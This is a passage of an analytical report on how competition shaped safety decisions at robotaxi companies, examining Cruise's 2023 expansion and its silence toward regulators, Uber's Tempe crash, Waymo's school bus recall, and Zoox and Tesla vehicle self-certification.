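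Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition increased risk-taking. It suggests that people in a race react to each other more than to the stated danger. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with AI models as players in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found no common strategy. Some models' choices changed when the researchers reworded the task without changing the rules, so these results are weak evidence of how companies behave.

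### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, about 100 a day, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). If robotaxis are even slightly safer than human drivers, replacing those drivers sooner saves lives. The cars can also improve with experience, and a company can send one software fix to its whole fleet. Under liability law, a company pays for the crashes its cars cause but earns nothing for those they prevent, and nobody can sue over a death that an earlier launch would have avoided. This could make companies too cautious, and competition might offset that.

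*The Enemy of Good*, a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, compared allowing autonomous vehicles on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The study used 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people adopted the cars, how quickly the cars improved and how much people drove. According to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them.

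In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a paired scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

RAND describes the model as a way to work out what a user's own assumptions imply, so its results are not forecasts. The most important assumptions are that early autonomous cars are safer than human drivers and that they improve faster when they drive more miles. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. It also disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said that he and his employers had no influence on the report.

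The study makes a strong case against waiting for near-perfection, but a much weaker one for launching a few months before a rival. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering Cruise's five million miles would have been involved in about 0.06 deaths on average. A fleet 10 percent safer would have saved 0.006 lives. Almost all the benefit of an early launch must therefore come from faster learning and growth, and companies can do some of that learning with a safety driver in the car.

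Early crashes could also set the technology back. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, and thought the best time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Groves said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that deaths among an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years." Assuming a freeze would last that long, and ignoring differences between early and late years, a one-year industry-wide delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a freeze by more than 5 percentage points.

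It is unclear whether extra care would reduce the risk by that much. After the October 2023 crash, California suspended only Cruise, and Waymo kept expanding. Officials can evidently distinguish between companies, at least when one has also withheld information, so an industry-wide freeze seems less likely, and a careful company can gain from a careless rival's crash.

### When competition improves safety

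Competition rewards whatever buyers and officials can see, which can include safety. Waymo already publishes safety reports, and *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) cites its claim of 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If riders and cities could compare that figure with a rival's, measured the same way, a company could win business by being safer. Baumann and Heine describe earlier theoretical work in which buyers can infer a product's safety from its price, even without published data, because competition forces prices down to costs. That seems unlikely to work for robotaxis while companies are still subsidizing rides to attract customers.

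Askell and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and buyers together make it expensive to sell unsafe products. Robotaxis need regulation and liability more than most products do, because even a well-informed passenger may care mostly about the risk to passengers. An insurer that pays injured pedestrians' claims has a direct reason to care about pedestrians' safety too, provided it can see how a company's cars behave before setting the premium.

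## The evidence that competition drove Cruise's expansion

Permit filings, fleet counts and public targets show that Cruise grew very fast before the crash. The evidence about why it grew, including whether it was racing Waymo, is weaker because most of it comes from people who spoke to reporters after October 2023, usually anonymously.

### How fast Cruise grew

| Date | Cruise's robotaxi service |
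|---|---|
| February 2022 | Driverless rides open to the public in San Francisco |
| June 2022 | Paid driverless rides begin, at night and in part of the city |
| End of 2022 | 70 robotaxis in San Francisco |
| August 2023 | 300 robotaxis at night and 100 by day in San Francisco |
| October 2023 | About 400 driverless cars nationwide, with limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami as well |

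Mathews gives the launch date and the count for the end of 2022, but also dates paid rides to February, four months before Cruise had a permit to charge for them. Cruise gave the August figures at a CPUC hearing, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The night fleet had more than quadrupled in about eight months. After San Francisco came Phoenix and Austin, where Cruise expected to expand by the end of 2022, according to The New York Times' *Stuck on the Streets of San Francisco in a Driverless Car* (2022). By the following autumn, Cruise was testing in 15 cities across 10 states, according to a New York Times article republished by The Star. Axios reported that Cruise planned to deploy robotaxis in more than a dozen cities in 2024.

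The revenue targets required far more growth than this. One of Mathews' sources said that Cruise had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023. Its public target was $1 billion in 2025, although *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) gives the year as 2024. Cruise charged an average of $10.50 per ride in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators* (2023). At that price, $150 million a year takes about 39,000 rides a day, or 98 for each of Cruise's 400 cars, and $1 billion takes about 260,000 rides a day. If we assume that each car could manage 30 rides a day, Cruise would have needed about 1,300 cars for the internal goal and 8,700 for the public one. Vogt predicted a fleet of one million by 2030.

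Meanwhile, Cruise's losses grew to $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, from $1.36 billion in the same period of 2022, according to *GM boss Mary Barra’s high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs* (Hetzner, 2023). Fortune (2023) put the total loss since the end of 2019 at nearly $6 billion. Each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, by the Times' account, and the company had about 1.5 operations workers per car. At $10.50 a ride, adding cars therefore almost certainly increased the losses in the short run. Cruise must have expected growth to help in some other way, perhaps by securing new cities before a rival did, improving the software or persuading investors to keep funding it.

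### The permit dispute of August 2023

By the summer of 2023, Cruise could already carry passengers without a driver anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, but it could charge them only at night and in part of the city. It had asked the CPUC in December 2022 to lift those limits on fares. Waymo also asked for permission to run an unlimited fleet on more than 95 percent of the city's road miles. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) described Waymo as trying to follow in Cruise's steps.

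San Francisco objected to more than the unplanned stops that 911 callers had reported. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's summary, the city's agencies said Cruise cars had obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose, entered an emergency scene, and blocked buses and light rail. The agencies warned that daytime service would delay many more passengers. They asked the commission to create measures of driverless readiness and give the public at least 30 days to review the results before any expansion. In a CNBC report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise*, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, counted more than 75 incidents and compared the situation to "playing Russian roulette."

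Cruise had told Fortune in January that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for a long time because they are designed to err on the side of caution. This may be a fair defense of any one stop, but it doesn't address the disruption to everyone else when a growing fleet keeps stopping in traffic.

The commission approved both companies' requests on August 10 by three votes to one, after six and a half hours of public comment. Its president, Alice Reynolds, said the decision had to rest on evidence and "on the proper scope of our authority," as quoted in SF-Marin Food Bank's *Driverless cars to fill the streets of San Francisco*. The city had argued that Cruise's rate of injury crashes appeared much higher than that of human drivers. The commission rejected this comparison because it extrapolated from about 790,000 miles and ignored differences between types of road. It also noted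 that three of the four injury crashes had happened with a safety driver in the car, and that in three of the four another road user had rear-ended the Cruise car.

Those objections to the city's statistics were reasonable, but the commission described the record too favorably. It wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm, yet its appendix describes a June 2022 crash after which people in both vehicles received medical treatment, allegedly for minor injuries.

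The vote had less effect than the argument over it suggested. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that both companies could already offer these rides for free. A refusal would therefore have cost Cruise revenue but left its cars on the road.

On August 16, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, asked the commission to pause the expansion, Wind Newspaper reported. The next night, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck responding to an emergency, and the Cruise passenger went to the hospital. A day later, the DMV told Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the department finished investigating and the company took "appropriate corrective actions." The order came from the state, although the headline of Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) attributes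 it to the city. Cruise later changed how its cars detect sirens.

The cut halved Cruise's fleet in San Francisco but did not apply to its service in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the California DMV has no authority. Mathews reports that Cruise remained on a fast track to grow until the DMV suspended its permits in October. The same day, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that Cruise had "tremendous opportunity to grow and expand" and that safety would be the "gating factor."

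### What insiders said about Vogt's motives

The most direct testimony about a race comes from people who attended Cruise's management meetings. They told Bloomberg, in Welch's article, that Vogt was determined to establish operations, customers and name recognition across the country before Waymo did. They compared the contest to the early competition between the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. The New York Times also reported that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft, and that company insiders blamed Cruise's problems on a tech industry culture, led by Vogt, that "prioritized speed over safety."

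Bloomberg's sources were in a position to hear what Vogt said, and its account agrees with the Times's. But both outlets relied on anonymous sources, and some of the same people may have spoken to both. The sources also spoke after the crash, when employees had reason to blame their chief executive for it. Vogt did not reply to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Cruise declined to make him available to the Times. General Motors told the Times that it believed in Cruise's mission and technology and supported its steps to put safety first.

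Craig Glidden, the General Motors general counsel who became a president of Cruise after the crash, told The New York Times in 2024 that Cruise had long been "really moving fast" while its competitors had not. His position makes him a credible witness to Cruise's pace, though he had an interest in presenting the new management as a break with the old. He did not say why Cruise had moved fast. If its competitors were going slowly, Cruise was not simply keeping up with them, and may have been trying to build a lead while it could.

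Better evidence that being first mattered comes from before the crash. In August 2022, Barra told Fortune that Cruise was "the first company" to deploy a robotaxi service in San Francisco and that it was charging for rides with no driver. Executives usually emphasize such achievements to business magazines, but the remark shows that General Motors presented Cruise's early start as an advantage.

One former employee described to Mathews a constant sense that General Motors was watching and expected results, that the cars had to get on the road, and that "Waymo is better than us." This account mixes pressure from an owner with fear of a rival, and the two probably can't be separated. *The end of Cruise is the beginning of a risky new phase* similarly describes Vogt as under growing pressure to bring in money to offset the losses while competing directly with Waymo.

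Vogt also had a reason to hurry that did not depend on Waymo. Former employees told the Times he believed that the faster Cruise moved, the more lives it would save. Another told Mathews that Vogt brought up drunk driving and road deaths at almost every company-wide meeting. Someone who believes this will want to expand quickly even without a competitor, and may find it easier to dismiss warnings.

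### The warnings Cruise had

According to Michigan Public (2023), The Intercept obtained internal documents indicating that Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children. Internal documents are better evidence of what a company knew than employees' later recollections. These documents do not explain the October 2 crash, however, because the pedestrian was an adult and the software had classified her correctly before the Nissan hit her.

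The Times reported that workers had to help Cruise's cars remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles, citing two people familiar with the operation. This suggests that the cars were far less independent than the word "driverless" implies. But we can't tell from the figure how much of this help was routine and how much was for emergencies. Mathews describes staff suggesting a route to a car that was stuck or unsure, which is different from preventing a crash. Frequent requests for help could be a sign of caution, but they show that the business still depended heavily on human labor as it expanded.

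After a Cruise car collided with a Toyota Prius traveling in a bus lane in June 2022, employees suggested that the cars temporarily avoid streets with such lanes. Former employees told the Times that Vogt vetoed the idea because he thought the cars had to keep driving those streets to master them. According to Cruise, the Prius was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone and drove straight ahead from a turn lane, so keeping the cars on those streets was not obviously reckless. Cruise later changed its software to reduce the risk of similar crashes.

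That same month, about a dozen Cruise cars stopped in one intersection and blocked traffic for hours. Glidden and other General Motors executives questioned whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, according to Welch, and people at Cruise debated running fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. Welch's sources said Vogt dismissed the concerns.

Employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews that the vehicles "were not ready" and that staff had said so, citing the number of "unwanted public interactions" in an internal database. Another said they had been "thoroughly tested" before paid service began, with billions of simulated miles, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This employee also said Cruise shrank or stopped the fleet in response to small problems in 2022. Both could be right, since Mathews' sources describe a shift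 in 2023, when Vogt became focused on scale. One source claimed he was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night." Fortune (2023) quoted Vogt in August as saying there were "no shortcuts" to launching self-driving cars.

Koopman considers the removal of safety drivers premature and writes that business and publicity interests seem to have motivated it. He treats the repeated interference with emergency crews as ample warning. The interference is well documented, but he infers the motive without citing any internal discussion of the decision. Cruise also had the DMV's permission to operate without safety drivers. Still, a driver could have moved a car out of a fire crew's way in seconds, so Cruise could have remedied the city's main complaint simply by paying for safety drivers.

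### The pace of expansion

Competition with Waymo probably made Cruise enter new cities sooner. Bloomberg's sources said Cruise wanted to get established in them before Waymo, which fits its expansion across several states while it was losing money. A need for more practice explains the expansion less well, because Cruise could have kept learning in San Francisco, which a General Motors executive had called one of the most complex environments for the technology.

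The revenue targets are a serious alternative explanation for the expansion, since San Francisco alone probably could not have supplied 260,000 rides a day. But they are partly related to competition, because Cruise also had to compete for capital. General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, so even $1 billion in annual revenue would have covered less than half the annual cost.

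Cruise was also setting ambitious deadlines before it competed with Waymo in San Francisco. It had hoped to run a robotaxi service by the end of 2019. The Information reported in 2018 that Cruise might miss that goal and that its test cars were still repeatedly involved in crashes or near-crashes. A sudden race in 2023 is therefore an incomplete explanation for Cruise's expansion. Rivalry may still have been a cause, since Dan Ammann, General Motors' president at the time and later Cruise's chief executive, was already comparing Cruise with Waymo in 2017.

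No public document shows how fast Cruise would have grown without Waymo. The number of competitors also provides little evidence, since Cruise's fleet grew fastest after Ford shut down another robotaxi company, Argo AI, in late 2022. If competition mattered, the contest with one strong rival drove Cruise, not the number of competitors.

### The design of the car

The evidence that competition shaped the pullover maneuver is much weaker. Koopman suggests that intense criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved out of traffic after a collision without waiting for remote assistance. He presents this as speculation ("One can imagine"), and the published documents neither confirm nor contradict it.

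The timing is uncertain too. Koopman cites an August 12, 2023, newspaper report about Cruise cars clogging streets in the North Beach neighborhood, published only seven weeks before the crash. Complaints about stopped cars went back to 2022, so they could have influenced an earlier design decision, but Cruise has not published the date it adopted the rule.

Even if Koopman is right, the pressure came from the city and the public, and a robotaxi company with no competitors would have faced it too. Competition could have contributed indirectly by pushing Cruise to run a larger fleet, which would block more streets and attract more complaints. It might also have left engineers less time to test what the car would do with a person underneath it. Both links are plausible, but nobody has produced a schedule, message or design review that supports either.

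### The silence toward regulators

In October 2023, Cruise had an obvious commercial reason to avoid attention from the DMV. The department had halved Cruise's San Francisco fleet six weeks earlier, and the cut was apparently still in force, since about 200 of the company's 400 cars were in the city when it stopped driverless service. If Cruise had described the dragging, it could have delayed the fleet's return to full size, or lost its permits and with them its competitive position against Waymo.

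A company can fear losing its permits even if it has no rival. The internal messages that most directly explain Cruise's silence are about bad press, and leaders' refusal to correct the false press statement fits that concern better than a race for customers. Cruise also gave NHTSA the full video on the first day. Competition may have made bad news more damaging, but there is no direct evidence that anyone kept quiet to stay ahead of Waymo.

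### Explanations that do not need a rival

Vogt's leadership explains several decisions that competition alone does not. He overruled the proposal on bus lanes, and two people told Bloomberg that he wanted Cruise to stand up to regulators the way Tesla's Elon Musk does. Cruise's behavior after he resigned supports this explanation. Waymo was further ahead than before, which should have increased the pressure to hurry, yet Cruise's new executives said they were in no rush. They required unanimous agreement among themselves on safety decisions, such as when to take the next step in deployment. This shows that a strong rival did not force Cruise to hurry, although the comparison with Vogt's tenure is imperfect because Cruise had also lost its permits and General Motors had cut its budget by $1 billion.

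General Motors shares responsibility for that leadership. Ammann had wanted to get the robotaxi service right before spreading Cruise's technology to other products. He left at the end of 2021 after disagreements with Barra, including over whether to take Cruise public. General Motors executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, and Cruise reported all major incidents to General Motors. According to Welch, General Motors deliberately left Cruise independent to preserve its start-up culture. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who studies automotive technology, told the Times that Vogt was "very Silicon Valley" in his willingness to take risks, and that this explained both Cruise's success and its mistakes.

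Cruise's hostility toward outsiders explains its silence better than its expansion. Two former employees told Mathews that senior leaders resisted working with San Francisco's police and regulators. Cruise also faced hostility. Vandals slashed tires and threw rocks at windshields, and one man repeatedly chased the cars with a hatchet, sometimes with passengers inside. On a podcast, the head of the city's transportation agency made inaccurate statements about the data that companies shared with regulators, which the podcast later corrected. People who feel under attack may be less willing to volunteer damaging facts, whether or not they have a competitor.

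Weak oversight made Cruise's expansion easier. The CPUC had set no performance thresholds that Cruise had to meet before expanding. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2023, it did not know how many relevant pedestrian incidents had occurred. 404 Media attributed this largely to the public having no easy way to report unsafe driving by autonomous vehicles. But weak oversight can't explain why Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, which was subject to the same rules.

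### What Waymo's slower pace means

In 2023, San Francisco became the first city where two rival driverless services operated side by side, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025). Competition alone does not seem to determine how companies behave, because Waymo faced it too but did not rush. Waymo had driven 20 million miles with people in the cars before going driverless, by Mathews' account, and it opened in far fewer cities than Cruise.

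Waymo was more cautious than Cruise, but mainly in that it tested for longer and expanded less widely. In August 2023, it had 250 cars in San Francisco, more than Cruise ran by day and not far below Cruise's night fleet. Like Cruise, it sought permission to charge fares at any hour, and its cars also stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles.

Waymo's behavior therefore shows that competition alone was not enough to cause Cruise's conduct, though it could still have contributed. The same rivalry can put more pressure on a company that believes its technology is worse, or whose owner is losing patience with the cost. Cruise may have been in both positions. It was the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, yet at least one employee remembered hearing that Waymo was better. A company whose lead is valuable but insecure has a reason to use it quickly to gain customers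 and territory. Vogt's appetite for risk would have made Cruise more likely to do so, and General Motors and the regulators left him room to do it.

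## Deployment decisions at Uber, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

At Cruise, the effect of competition is hard to separate from the effects of Vogt's leadership and General Motors' money. Four other companies made comparable decisions under different managers and owners. Uber and Waymo had to decide how to run cars already on the road, while Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, had to decide how to get vehicles without steering wheels past federal safety standards.

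| Company | What rivals were doing | Decision about a safeguard | What went wrong | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017–18 | Waymo had begun testing without safety drivers | Cut the operators in each car from two to one | A test car killed a pedestrian | A detailed account from federal investigators |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Cruise had closed; Tesla and Zoox were starting small services | Kept driving at school hours while fixing a fault | Cars passed stopped school buses | The cause of the first fault, but not the number of incidents |
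| Zoox, 2022–26 | Waymo and Cruise were expanding with conventional cars | Certified its own vehicle, then sought an exemption | NHTSA investigated the certification | That Zoox stopped claiming to meet the standards |
| Tesla, 2025–26 | Waymo had a much larger driverless service | Certified its own vehicle and sought no exemption | NHTSA opened an investigation of the certification | Little about Tesla's legal reasoning |

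### Uber and the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, had a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

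The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, as the car approached at about 45 mph. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. When it detected her, the car was more than 300 feet away and could have stopped in about 85 feet at 0.8 g, the braking rate assumed earlier for the Cruise car.

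The software recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, it could not avoid the pedestrian within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it to rely on the safety driver rather than brake hard just to make a collision less severe. This kind of design prevents sudden stops over false alarms, but in this case hard braking would have made the collision less severe. At 39 mph, the speed at which the car hit her, it would cover about 69 feet in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 0.8 g after a half-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph, which pedestrians are far more likely to survive.

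Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, without fully replacing them. That left the safety driver as the last protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings.

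Less than five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per vehicle to one, while Cruise and other companies used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had installed a tablet that made monitoring simpler, but the NTSB concluded that removing the second person made the remaining operator's task harder and took away a backup. Fortune also reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

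Some evidence suggests that Uber was in a hurry. The New York Times reported days after the crash that the company wanted to open a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions for its cars in California the year before. The two companies may have counted interventions differently, but a gap that large suggests that Uber was well behind Waymo and that its deadline was ambitious.

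In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. It did not mention deadlines or rivals. Cruise was also competing with Waymo at the time and kept two people in each car, so competition did not force Uber to remove one from its cars.

Uber's changes after the crash suggest that the company could have had better safeguards in place before it. Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking available. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognized the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

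Much of what the public knows about the Tempe crash comes from the NTSB's published investigation. Arizona had not required companies to apply for permission to test or to explain how they would keep operators attentive, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads.

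### Waymo's growth

Waymo tested with safety drivers for far longer than Cruise before removing them, but it has since grown much larger than Cruise ever was. Its system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October, according to NHTSA. At that rate, Waymo drives as far every two and a half weeks as Cruise's driverless cars had driven in total by the time of the 2023 crash. A fault that appears once in ten million miles would appear about every five weeks.

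Waymo's fleet has also grown. Its recall filings listed 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation system in December 2025 and 3,871 in June 2026. In October 2026, the press reported that the company planned to expand to 20,000 vehicles.

Much of this growth came after General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, which removed Waymo's closest rival. This counts somewhat against the idea that close competition determines how fast companies expand. No public document shows why Waymo is expanding. It may be trying to establish itself in new cities before Tesla and Zoox arrive, the motive insiders attributed to Vogt. It may also be growing because its cars work well enough and people want the rides.

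### The school bus recall

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features to keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles," including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus but then drove past it because their software determined that they were in its way.

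This resembles the fault in Cruise's pullover maneuver. Each company had programmed its cars not to block traffic, and in each case a car stopped correctly but then moved when it should have stayed put. Such a rule is dangerous if the car can apply it when people are close by.

Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October. The company installed an update on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and decided on December 2 to file a recall. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions related to the fault.

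The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, had been asking Waymo for more than an update. In a letter that NHTSA later published, the district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have it. If Waymo's letter assured the district that the problem was already solved, the unfinished installation does not excuse that assurance.

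The district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

This was Waymo's clearest choice between service and caution. It would have lost some rides by pausing for a few hours on school days, and it could have resumed driving during those hours once the district's cameras showed that the update worked. The district had little power to force a pause. The tickets were $300 each, so tickets for all 19 violations would have totaled $5,700.

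### After the fix

The violations continued on January 12, 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

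The update could not have prevented this error, because it corrected a different fault. The car had stopped and sent an appropriate question to a person hundreds of miles away, who gave the wrong answer. Remote assistance therefore needs testing as part of the driving system, particularly if a car will act on one person's answer and a mistake could endanger a child.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers on that road did no better. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accuses the company of wording its comparison with human drivers misleadingly, and says its conduct makes him feel it cares more about expanding and pleasing investors than about children's safety. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, but his complaint that Waymo chose to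 keep driving near school buses after at least two failed fixes is better supported.

By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to Education Week (2026). News stories published that November still gave the older totals of 19 and six.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a company's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. The agency will also try to determine what caused the incidents that followed the update.

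Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Without that total, the statement that most of them came after the fix is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents over both periods, more than half would have come after the update even if the update had cut the weekly rate by 70 percent. Fleet growth would raise that share further.

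The update seems to have helped at first. The Austin district recorded only four more violations in the two months after its letter, though that period included the winter break. But the update did not end the problem, and if there were many later incidents, Waymo must have either missed part of the original fault or introduced new ones.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March." It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for continually updated software (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

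The claim about citations is encouraging but narrow. A citation requires someone to record the violation and an official to act on it, and the first incident in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer vacation. The rate at which Waymo's cars passed the stopped school buses they met, based on the cars' recordings, would be much more informative.

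Waymo has still been more open than Cruise was in October 2023. Its recall report explains how the fault arose and when staff discovered it. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a Santa Monica school, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal crash report five days later.

Waymo issued two more recalls that spring. One concerned cars that could drive onto flooded roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The other came after cars entered closed freeway construction zones at freeway speed, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Frequent recalls can mean that a company looks for faults and admits them, but they also show that Waymo was still discovering basic gaps in its cars' driving after more than 100 million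 miles.

### Zoox, Tesla and the missing steering wheel

Waymo and Cruise ran their services with modified conventional cars, which met federal safety standards when built. Zoox and Tesla designed vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. Some federal standards were written for human drivers and specify equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors.

A company whose vehicle has no driver's controls can wait for NHTSA to change its safety standards, ask for an exemption, or certify the vehicle itself on the theory that a standard for those controls does not apply to a car without a driver. An exemption gives legal certainty, but federal law has long limited each company to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year, a serious constraint for a carmaker planning mass production.

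Zoox, like Tesla later, began by certifying its own vehicle. It did so in July 2022, and NHTSA began investigating in March 2023 (Gear Live, 2026). Zoox eventually agreed to stop saying that the vehicle met the standards and applied for an exemption. NHTSA approved a limited commercial service in July 2026, four years after the original certification (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

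Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with the Model Y, which has a steering wheel and pedals. A Tesla safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not easily steer it. Tesla started running some cars without monitors in January 2026. In California, where it had no permit for driverless service, it kept a driver behind the wheel.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of its new Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards. The agency opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car. It appeared to still be open in early December.

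Self-certification is the normal procedure, so Tesla did not skip a required approval. The dispute is over the word "applicable." NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive, but it had not finished the change when Tesla launched. The proposal suggests that regulators see little safety value in a pedal nobody will use, but also that they think the current rule requires one. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported NHTSA's position that existing standards remain in force until it completes the new ones.

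The standards do not cover driving ability, so an exempted Zoox or a properly certified Cybercab could still drive badly. After their crashes, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and Cruise returned to the road with human drivers. A company whose cars have no steering wheel cannot easily take these precautions unless it attaches temporary controls.

Confidence in Tesla's software therefore matters more, and the company's record of reporting crashes gives some reason for concern. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it had found numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla has also redacted much of what it files. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, accused the company of promoting its Full Self-Driving feature with misleading safety statistics. That feature requires an attentive human driver,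 so neither the statistics nor the criticism is direct evidence of how safe a Cybercab is.

According to a March 2026 Associated Press report in Newsday, NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Full Self-Driving had failed to warn drivers quickly enough that fog or other poor conditions were preventing its cameras from detecting hazards. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so if it has the same weakness, it must both recognize that its cameras are impaired and stop safely by itself.

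Tesla was well behind Waymo when it launched the Cybercab, and waiting for the rule change would have put it further behind. That is a plausible motive for not waiting, but Waymo did not create Tesla's legal problem. Tesla could have expanded with the Model Y, which needed no exemption, and applied for a Cybercab exemption at the same time.

### How much competition explains

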